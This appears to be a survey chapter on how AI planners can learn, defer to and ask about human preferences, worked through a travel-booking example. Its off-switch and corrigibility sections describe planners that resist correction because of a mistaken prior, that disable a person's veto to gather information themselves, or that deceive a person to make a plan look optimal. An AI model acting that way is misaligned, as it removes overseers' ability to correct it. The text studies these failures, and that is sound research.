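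A planner could also learn the human model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to learning biases and preferences together from the same behaviour. Studying a person's choices where her preferences are already clear is more promising. If two tickets differ only in price and she often buys the more expensive one, the planner learns how careful she is without guessing what she wants.

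*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to make people's answers fit the model. Participants first learn a reward function. They then see figures calculated from it, are trained to follow a model, or answer a reworded question. A planner could use the training or the new wording with real travellers, but not the figures, because calculating them requires knowing the travellers' preferences.

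### Preferences that change during the interaction

All these methods become less reliable if the person changes while the planner is learning. Suppose the traveller starts with w = 0.5, gets used to fast trains, and ends with w = 0.8. The planner assumes a fixed weight and β = 1, and has seen as many choices between p3 and p7 before the change as after it. It will estimate w at about 0.66 and book p7, although she now wants p1.

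Behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same, because people learn how to get what they want. The traveller may switch from p7 to p3 only because she has discovered that p3 exists. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that people follow a fixed policy, and sets out to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning. To distinguish learning from a change of preference, the planner needs some record of what the traveller knew when she chose.

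The planner itself may cause the change, for instance by mostly showing her fast trains. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. The same event can then be good by her earlier preferences but bad by her later ones. The paper compares eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve such a person. Each definition either risks allowing undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

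A traveller with w = 2/3 has a burden of at least 9.67 whichever of the seven plans the planner books, but one who cares only about time can have a burden of 4. A planner that tries to minimise the first traveller's burden as she will later judge it could therefore do best by persuading her that money does not matter.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and at each step. The limit depends on the setting, so a teaching system might be allowed as much influence as a human tutor. To enforce the limit, the system has to measure how much the person's preferences have changed, and errors in its model of the person can lead it to report a change when the preferences are stable or to miss a real change.

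## Instructions that leave things out

Suppose the traveller tells the planner to use a weight of 0.7. She has looked at the seven plans, all daytime trips, and at this weight the planner books p3, as she hoped. A month later, a company starts running a night coach on the same route, with a time of 6 and a cost of 8. Its burden is 6.6, against 9.4 for p3, so a planner that follows her instruction literally will book the coach. She never said whether she minds spending a night on the road, because no such trip existed when she gave the instruction.

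When her instructions leave something out, the planner can treat her preference as uncertain, or it can rule out anything new until she agrees to it. It can also consider what she believed about the available trips when she gave the instructions.

### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about the one its author has in mind. They assume that people tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the situations they are thinking of. If r̃ is the stated reward function, r* the true one and M the environment the author had in mind, then

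P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[r*(ξ)])

where ξ is the behaviour that a system following r̃ would show in M. The expectation measures how good this behaviour is by the author's true standards, and β is how skilled she is at writing reward functions. This is the noisy-choice model again, with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over r*.

In the seven-plan example, assume that the planner books the best plan for whatever weight the traveller states, and that she could have stated any weight from 0 to 1. With β = 1, she is about 14 times as likely to say 0.7 if her true weight is 0.7 as if it is 0.5. Any statement between 2/3 and 10/13 leads to p3, so the planner learns that p3 suits her, not that her true weight is exactly 0.7. A true weight of 0.75 fits her statement slightly better than 0.7 does, because p3 then has a larger advantage over p7, the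 plan that most other statements would have led to.

Her statement gives the planner no information about nights on the road. Let z be the burden of one such night. None of the seven plans includes a night, so z does not affect the formula, and every value of z is as probable as it was before she spoke. Suppose the planner considers all values from −10 to 10 equally likely, since she might hate the coach or be glad to save a hotel bill. The expected burden of the coach is still 6.6, so a planner using the expected-value rule books it. Its largest possible burden is 16.6, so a planner using maximin books p3.

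Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner that samples reward functions from the distribution and picks the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. They chose this maximin rule because the expected-value rule depends only on the average reward function, so using it would discard the uncertainty they have just inferred.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world where an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She has in mind a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and her reward function favours short routes that avoid the grass. The robot then works on maps that are 5% lava. Because Alice's map has no lava, the robot would behave the same way there whatever weight she gave lava, so her reward function is no evidence that lava is safe. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through the lava, while one that uses inverse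 reward design goes round it.

In a harder version, the robot has no label for lava. It sees each square as 50 numbers, and Alice's reward function comes from a regression on 1,000 examples of the terrain she knows. The robot still avoided the lava far more often than a literal one, because reward functions that happen to penalise lava explain her choice equally well. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned on these labels with a reward function that is linear in the raw numbers.

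This caution can also rule out good options. The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and the planner keeps a traveller who loves night coaches on p3. The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. If the planner gives each trip a 1 for travelling by day instead of a 1 for travelling by night, the unknown number applies to the seven daytime trips. The largest burden of p3 is then 19.4, the coach's stays at 6.6, and the planner books the coach under maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards against a reference point, such as the typical behaviour in the environment the author had in mind. If daytime trips are the reference, the uncertainty applies to the coach again.

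They also tried choosing the worst reward function separately at each step. No single person could hold all of these reward functions at once, which was the earlier objection to step-by-step regret. Here, choosing separately made the robot more reliable, because a small sample may not contain one reward function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

The experiments involved no real designers, and the model treats a designer's mistakes as independent slips. It also works poorly if none of its candidate reward functions is close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true reward functions can differ from the set a person can write down. This matters if the traveller can state her wishes only through a slider between time and cost.

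People can supply more evidence by writing several reward functions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate one for each environment, and the system combines them, treating each as an observation of a single true reward function. The paper reports that this method took designers less work and produced better results. If the traveller gave separate instructions for a holiday that included a night train, the planner would have some evidence about z.

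### Asking before changing anything

Inverse reward design does not ask the person questions and accepts that it will miss some opportunities. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a stricter rule but allowed the planner to ask. Their planner describes the world by features, such as the position of a box or the state of a carpet, and sorts them into three groups. It may change free features and must not change locked ones. The remaining features are unknown, meaning the planner has not been told whether it may change them, and it leaves them as they are until the person gives permission.

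To find the best policy under this rule, the planner uses a linear program over the visitation frequencies f(s, a) and adds the constraint

f(s, a) = 0

for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If any policy meets the constraints, the program finds the best one.

The next step is to decide which unknown features are worth asking about. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The robot can instead go through an open door, get past some boxes by moving one or walking round them all, and then open a second door. A third box and a third door are also unknown features, but no sensible route touches them, so their status makes no difference.

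A feature is relevant if the best policy would change it under some combination of permissions. To find the relevant features, the planner first computes the best policy with every unknown feature free to change, and lists the features that policy changes. It then locks the listed features in different combinations, computes the best policy for each combination, and adds any new features those policies change to the list. It stops when it finds no new features. The example has four relevant features and so 16 combinations, but the planner can skip 11 of them because it already has the answer.

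Zhang and colleagues then let the planner ask one question about at most k features, which it chooses by minimax regret. They tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six office with ten carpets and one route that always avoided them. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search and took less time. A greedy method that builds the question one feature at a time performed about as well for short questions, but worse when many carpets were relevant and the question could cover only some of them.

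The greedy method also led the robot to waste questions when a user might allow a change only if the robot undid it. The robot asked whether it could open a door and whether it could leave the door open. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet instead, which is more useful because closing a door takes only one step.

In large problems, the robot has to take shortcuts when searching for a question to ask. It may then ask a less useful question, but the shortcuts cannot make its behaviour unsafe, because it still changes only what it knows it is free to change.

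The 2018 method needs a safe policy to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a planner that has none and must find one, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose the traveller's train is cancelled and she can reach her meeting in two ways. Both require moving her hotel booking. One also requires cancelling a dinner, and the other requires returning a hire car late. The planner assigns a 50% probability to her agreeing to move the hotel booking, and 60% to her agreeing to each of the other changes.

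With these probabilities, which come from one of the paper's examples, the planner asks 2.24 questions on average if it starts with the changes she is most likely to accept. If it starts with the hotel, it asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. But if she has a 90% chance of accepting the hotel and a 10% chance of accepting each of the others, starting with the hotel takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the dinner takes 2.09, because probably neither route is acceptable and two refusals are enough to establish this.

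The planner can stop asking questions when the person has agreed to every change in one plan, or refused at least one change in every plan. Zhang and colleagues' best method estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer, counting progress towards both outcomes. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, it asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, the optimal strategy needed about 41 seconds of computing per question, and their method needed far less.

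Both papers assume that permission for one change reveals nothing about another, and that the person understands the features and answers correctly. Someone also has to list the features. If the list omits nights on the road, the planner can't ask about them and has no reason to avoid the coach.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and suggests two other remedies. The robot can learn from the user's feedback, or someone can change the environment, for instance by rolling up the rug. That is sensible for a robot that crosses the room every day, though it leaves some of the work to the person.

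### The plan as the person sees it

In human-aware planning, the planner keeps an estimate of the person's model of the task alongside its own. For example, the traveller from earlier, who has a weight of 0.7, believes that the fast train, p1, costs 5 instead of 25. In her model, p1 has a burden of 4.3, so p3, at 9.4, looks like a poor choice.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, say that a plan needs no explanation if it is optimal in the person's model. A plan is explicable if it works in the planner's model and its burden in her model is close to the lowest she thinks possible. Here the explicable plan is p1. Its real burden on her is 10.3, which is 0.9 more than p3's.

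With model reconciliation, the planner keeps p3 and corrects her model. Telling her that the fast train costs 25 is enough to make p3 the best plan in her model too.

Neither approach is always practical. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) notes that an explanation may take too much communication, and that there may be no explicable plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) therefore makes the trade-off during planning, and reports that studies with people on a search and reconnaissance task supported the approach. For the traveller, the planner should explain p3 if reading one sentence about the fare adds less than 0.9 units of burden. Even if it adds more, p1 is a doubtful choice, because it leaves her mistaken about the price until she sees the bill.

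Explanations can be longer when the models differ on what actions require and what effects they have. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. The shortest explanation that makes the plan optimal in her model is that driving requires a tucked arm.

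This explanation stops working if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. She will then think the plan is missing a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. A longer explanation that includes both facts avoids this problem. The plan then remains optimal in her model, whatever else she learns about the planner's model.

To find the shortest explanation, the planner tries single corrections to the person's model, then pairs, and so on, until its plan is optimal in the corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems, creating the person's model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the planner's. Where the models differed in ten places, one to three corrections were enough, but in a logistics domain with five differences, the planner needed four or five. In a block-stacking domain, the search took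 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

All this assumes that the planner knows what the person believes. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) extends the method to a planner that is unsure. The planner marks some conditions and effects in its estimate of her model as possible, meaning that she may or may not have them in mind. With n of these, she could have any of 2ⁿ models. Separate explanations for each model might not fit together, so the planner looks for one set of corrections that works for every model.

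Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person watching Fetch already knows that driving requires a lowered torso. The short explanation, that driving requires a tucked arm, then has a 30% chance of failing. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls the total probability of the models in which an explanation works its robustness, which is 70% here. The longer explanation works in both models, so its robustness is 100%. It may tell her something she already knows, which the planner could avoid by first asking her what driving requires.

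Sometimes the planner's own model needs correcting instead. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to respond by trying to change the robot's model, but leave that to later dialogue. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the person a more active role: she adds restrictions to the planner's problem, such as requiring it to use the fast train, and compares the resulting plans. Her own model may change in the process, and she may conclude that her plan was better.

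*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) points out that the original method also assumes both models are deterministic. A traveller may think a tight connection usually works when it usually fails, and a model with only true and false facts cannot represent that mistake. There is also an ethical limit, which is that the corrections must be true in the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that a planner could otherwise make its plan look optimal by deceiving the person.

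### What the person expected to happen

Model reconciliation can assume that the planner has the right objective and the person has some false beliefs, but those beliefs may also have shaped the objective she stated. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state but mixes up the switches, so she rewards the robot for pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state.

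In this example, any reward function that leads to the safe state in reality will look wrong to her, because it doesn't lead there in her model. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a planner should not always follow inverse reward design in looking for one true reward function. The example depends on rewarding the robot for its actions, since a reward for being in the safe state would work both in her model and in reality. But people often include their idea of the solution in an instruction, as when the traveller asks for a particular train because she thinks it is the cheapest.

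Her expectation of what will happen carries over from her model to reality. The paper represents an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. This frequency must be zero for a state she wants the robot to avoid and above zero for one she wants it to reach. A reward function is misspecified if every policy she foresees under it meets her expectations, but some policy that is optimal in reality does not.

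The algorithm assumes that the planner knows her model, and that she expects it to behave optimally in that model. It then works as follows:

1. In her model, the planner lists the states that no optimal policy visits. All the states she wants it to avoid must be on this list, because she would otherwise have foreseen a policy that violates her expectations.
2. It also lists the states that every optimal policy visits. All the states she wants it to reach must be on this second list.
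3. In its own model, it looks for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second. A linear program does this by adding a penalty for each failure.
4. If there is no such policy, the penalties show which states are in conflict. The planner asks about them, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?", updates the lists and tries again.

Both lists are usually too long. The night coach is on the first list because it isn't in the traveller's model, whether or not she would mind it. If p3 goes through Lyon, Lyon is on the second list, since p3 is the only optimal plan in her model. The planner can satisfy both lists by booking p3, without asking her anything. If p3 is sold out, the planner may have to ask whether she needs to pass through Lyon, which she has probably never thought about.

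Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. The simulated person was wrong about some detail, such as the position of an obstacle, or did not know about a moving walkway. On average, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The 2018 side-effect method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

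The setup of these comparisons favours the new algorithm. The version of inverse reward design that was tested left out the inference the method is named after, and it could not ask questions. The side-effect method had to treat every feature as unknown, although it is designed to use what the planner already knows. The simulated person always answered correctly.

The algorithm guarantees that its policy meets all her expectations, but only if the planner has her model right. Otherwise, the lists may omit a state she cares about, and the planner will not ask about it. The linear program, as printed, also requires only that the frequency of a goal state be at least zero. Any policy satisfies this, so a positive minimum seems to be intended. The program also leaves out her stated rewards, so when two policies both meet her expectations, it does not favor the one with the higher reward.

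### What each method needs and what it costs

The four methods treat the night coach differently. The table covers the case where p3 is still available and the planner's features include "a night on the road".

| Method | What the planner must know | What it does about the coach | Cost to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | the trips she had in mind and the preferences she might have | avoids it, if it plans for the worst case | no effort, but she loses 2.8 if she would not have minded the coach |
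| Side-effect queries | every feature she might care about | avoids it until she agrees | one or more questions |
| Model reconciliation | her preferences, and her model or a set of possible ones | books it and tells her that it now exists | reading an explanation |
| Expectation alignment | her model and how she thinks the planner will act | avoids it and asks nothing | no effort, but the same possible loss of 2.8 |

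Model reconciliation is the only method that books the coach, because it treats her stated preferences as complete. This is its main weakness when an instruction leaves something out. It can correct her beliefs about the trips, but it cannot find out that she is unable to sleep on a coach.

Her model of the task is probably the hardest thing on the list to obtain. The planner can reconstruct which trips were on sale when she gave her instruction, and a developer can write a list of features, however incomplete. But her beliefs about fares and connections are in her head, and the tests of model reconciliation and expectation alignment described here simply supplied them to the planner. If the planner has to ask her for them, both methods require more from her than the table suggests.

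For a single trip, the planner can avoid most of this difficulty by telling her about the coach before it books anything. It could say that a new night coach is 1 unit faster and 7 units cheaper than p3, and that the planner will book p3 unless she prefers the coach. This corrects what she believes is available and asks for her permission. If she doesn't reply, she still gets the trip she expected.

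## Acting, deferring and asking as one planning problem

After finding the night coach, the planner can book it, keep the traveller on p3, ask her about it, or wait to see what she does. Most of the methods in the last section choose by rule, such as changing nothing without permission. An assistance game lets the planner calculate what each option is worth to her, taking into account the time she spends answering and the harm of a wrong booking.

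### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a machine with these parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a_H for the human and another set a_R for the machine
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state
- a set of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
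- a prior probability distribution over the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ

Both players know the prior, observe the state and see each other's actions, but only the human knows θ. For the traveller, θ could be her weight w and the burden z of a night on the road.

Because the human and the machine share the reward, the machine gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it, so nobody has to add separate rewards for learning or teaching. The machine also learns to satisfy the human's preferences rather than adopt them as its own. For example, a robot that sees people look for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee.

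The definition assumes that a θ exists for the human to know. A traveller who cannot rank p3 and p7 has no single weight, so most of the results below apply to unknown preferences but not to incomplete ones.

### From a game to a single planner's problem

The planner controls only its own actions, so it needs a human model to predict hers. Suppose this is a fixed policy π_H(a_H | s, θ), such as the noisy-choice model. The game then becomes a POMDP with the machine as the only decision-maker, a result that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit to Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020). The conversion has four steps:

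1. **Hidden state.** The state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ). The planner sees s but not θ, which stays the same throughout.
2. **Transitions and rewards.** The human becomes part of the environment. The probability of reaching s′ is Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over her actions, and the planner averages the reward over her actions in the same way.
3. **Observations.** After each of her actions, the planner uses Bayes' rule and π_H to update its belief about θ from b to b′.
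4. **Choice.** The planner picks the action that achieves the maximum in

V(s, b) = max over a_R of E[R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · V(s′, b′)]

A question is one of the actions a_R. Its immediate reward is usually negative because it takes up her time, but her answer changes b′, which may lead to a better booking later. Waiting works the same way if the planner expects to see something informative.

In the coach example, p3 has a burden of 9.4 and the coach has a burden of 6.6 + z. Suppose z is equally likely to be −7.2, because travelling overnight saves her a hotel, or 8.8, because she cannot sleep on a coach. The coach is then either 10 better than p3 or 6 worse.

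| Option | Assumption | Expected gain over p3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep p3 | | 0 |
| Book the coach | she cannot cancel | 2 |
| Ask, then book | the question costs her 1 | 4 |
| Wait a day | her behaviour reveals z, but the coach sells out with probability 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Book the coach and tell her | she can cancel at a cost of 1 | 4.5 |

If she cannot cancel, the planner should ask. If the question lowered her payoff by 2 instead of 1, waiting would be better. If she can cancel, booking first is better than asking, because she has to cancel only when the coach turns out to be wrong for her.

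*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes penalties and corrections of this kind in a "conversational assistance game", where messages count as actions and the user can set the penalty for reading a question, answering it or receiving the wrong help.

### Learning a reward first

Many systems first learn a reward function and then optimise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an assistance game in which human and machine take turns during a learning phase, and the machine then acts alone during a deployment phase. The machine can learn nothing more in deployment, so its best policy is to maximise the reward for the average θ. If the learning phase ended before anybody had heard of the coach, the planner would average the two values of z and book the coach, for an expected gain of 2, compared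 with 4 for a planner that could still ask.

Keeping the phases apart also delays work that the machine could do immediately. An assistant helping to build a house can dig the foundation while still finding out what the roof should look like. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues as showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

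The two-phase game also shows why people may act differently with a machine than they would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did that here, the machine would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1, because the machine then makes 50 of each. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

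A machine that assumes she is maximising her immediate reward would conclude that she values the two equally. That does little harm here, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes the same wrong assumption whenever people try to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 different reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those that went straight for the highest reward. They worked best when the machine expected a moderate amount of noise, because a machine that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish reward functions with the same best route.

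### What deferring is worth

Sometimes the planner's main decision is whether to let the person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a machine with three options. It can carry out an act worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and let her decide. Only the human knows U.

Acting is worth E[U]. If she is rational, she allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

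Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the act being good for her and some to it being bad.

For the coach, U is 10 or −6 with equal chance, so booking it is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 5 on average, because she accepts the coach when U is 10 and otherwise keeps p3. Δ is therefore 3.

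Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth

½ · [10(1 − e) − 6e] = 5 − 8e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.375. If she chose by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, less than booking the coach outright. Her decision is useful to the planner only because it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

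Under the noisy-choice model, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Deferring is then better than booking if her consistency β is above about 0.06. At that value, she would refuse the coach 35% of the time when it suits her and accept it 41% of the time when it does not.

Whether the planner should defer depends on both its confidence and her error rate, e. If it assigns probability p to the coach being worth 10, deferring is better than booking when e is below 6(1 − p)/(6 + 4p).

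| Probability that the coach is worth 10 | Value of booking | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

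Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the act go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the gain from her decisions depending on U, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the machine at random.

In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Exaggerated uncertainty made it defer more but serve people worse, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

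### When the machine learns from messages

In the off-switch game, the machine starts with a belief about U. Benavoli and colleagues add the step in which it learns that belief, using a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to one without it. The human's message is a set of choices between options, which the machine uses to estimate her utility function and to find something that might improve on what she has now. The machine can then take the same three actions as in the off-switch game.

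An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also treated the problem as a game of incomplete information. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. They instead model a boundedly rational human, who tries to choose well but makes mistakes when options are close.

They showed that a machine defers to such a person only if it is uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because deferring must also be worth more than acting, as in the coach example. They also simulated 1,000 utility functions, each time giving the machine 30 noisy choices as the message. A machine that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions, so a rough measure of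 uncertainty seems much better than none.

The planner has less incentive to defer when messages are a burden to the traveller. If the planner is certain that the coach is worth 10 to her and a message takes away 1, deferring gives her 9 even if she never errs, so the planner books without asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control not to penalise messages. But reading messages takes time, and a planner that ignores this will interrupt too often. A firm rule about which bookings need her permission may suit her better.

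In this game, the human normally does best by sending an honest message, because the machine has the same objective as she does. But if she knew in advance that she would mistakenly reject a good proposal, she could do better by misleading the machine about her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues leave open what would happen over repeated interactions.

The machine can propose the option with the largest expected improvement or the one she is most likely to accept. Benavoli and colleagues call the second strategy "corporate", because it can lead to many rounds of messages, which would suit a company that charges by use. Under this strategy, if the machine knows her utility exactly and she is rational, it may propose anything slightly better than what she has, since she would accept that as readily as the best option.

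### When the incentive to defer disappears

The most serious objection is that the planner calculates Δ from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes this point to Ryan Carey, who argued in 2018 that a machine with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game. Suppose the planner is mistakenly 99% sure that the traveller would like the coach, and knows that she makes mistakes 5% of the time. It will book without asking, although at the true odds deferring is worth 4.6 and booking only 2. It would also book without asking if it had the right odds but wrongly believed that she makes mistakes 40% of the time.

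Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can happen in a simple building task and offer a partial solution. Two blocks are already stacked. A person adds a third block, then a robot adds a fourth. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. If she were working alone, she would have to start at the side to build the first shape, but could start in either place to build the second.

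A robot that reads her actions literally assumes she acts as if she were alone. Suppose it initially gives probability b to her wanting both blocks at the side. After she places a block there, it raises this to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she starts on top instead, it puts its block at the side. Either way she gets the wrong shape, and this happens whenever b is below 1/3, however rational the robot thinks she is.

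Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses her action partly to inform it. If she wanted one block on top, she would put it there first. So when she puts a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants both there, and it gets the shape right whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward.

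Their method corrects a wrong prior about goals, but it still depends on its model of the human. Someone who wants one block on top may start at the side without thinking, and this robot would build the wrong shape for her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what she does, so she has more control over the result. That is true of someone who has learned the convention, but they tested the method in a simulation of the two-shape task, with no human participants.

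Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise another objection themselves. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. If the planner could learn z from the traveller's old hotel bookings, it could disable her veto, look up the bookings and then decide. This would be worth 5, the same as deferring to her if she never errs and more than deferring if she sometimes does.

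Private information can also change the result, as Garber and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Suppose the coach is worth 6 to the traveller if its seats recline and −10 if they do not, with equal chance, and only the planner can see which kind it is. She would always refuse, because the coach is worth −2 to her on average. When the planner sees that the seats recline, booking without asking gains her 6 and deferring gains her nothing, even though she is rational and the planner knows her preferences exactly. The natural remedy is to tell her about the seats, after which deferring is also worth 6 if she believes the planner. The traveller may have private information too. If she has heard that the coach station is closed, the planner should let her overrule it even if it already knows her preferences exactly.

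Other proposals make deference independent of the planner's estimate of U. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. If the traveller said no to the coach, the planner would not book it even if it were 99% sure that she was wrong. The disadvantage is that the planner would obey a toddler too. *The Veto Variable* also describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training a system to defer, and penalising it for avoiding shutdown, could make deference a stable habit. The system would then not need to calculate an advantage each time it defers, but whether the habit would last in new situations is an empirical question.

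### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The POMDP gives the right answer in principle, but the planner can rarely compute it. Each action and response leads to a new belief, and the planner has to work out what to do under each. With seven actions and seven possible responses per step, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps. The problem is even harder if the person's beliefs can be wrong. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which studies assistance for people with biased beliefs, notes that standard methods often struggle with the large belief spaces that result.

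Finding the best policies for both players together adds another difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this problem to a different POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the human a rule with one action for each θ. With 11 possible weights and seven human actions, there are 7¹¹ such rules, or about two billion, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. The method also drops the assumption that she is rational. It made larger problems solvable, though they are still far smaller than most real tasks.

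Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated games in which the human's preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. As the number of rounds grows, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, and few travellers would do that.

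### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions and trained an assistant for a much larger game. In a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. Both players gain 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the goal and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

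They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns directly from rewards, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong. The shared reward also varied with the human's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. That search requires the reward and next state after each move, but here the reward depends on the hidden goal and the next state depends on what the human does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the goal's block at each location and the human's next action, as well as to suggest moves and estimate their long-term value. The search uses the predicted goal and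 human action to estimate the reward and next state.

They tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that had not appeared in training, using a simulated human.

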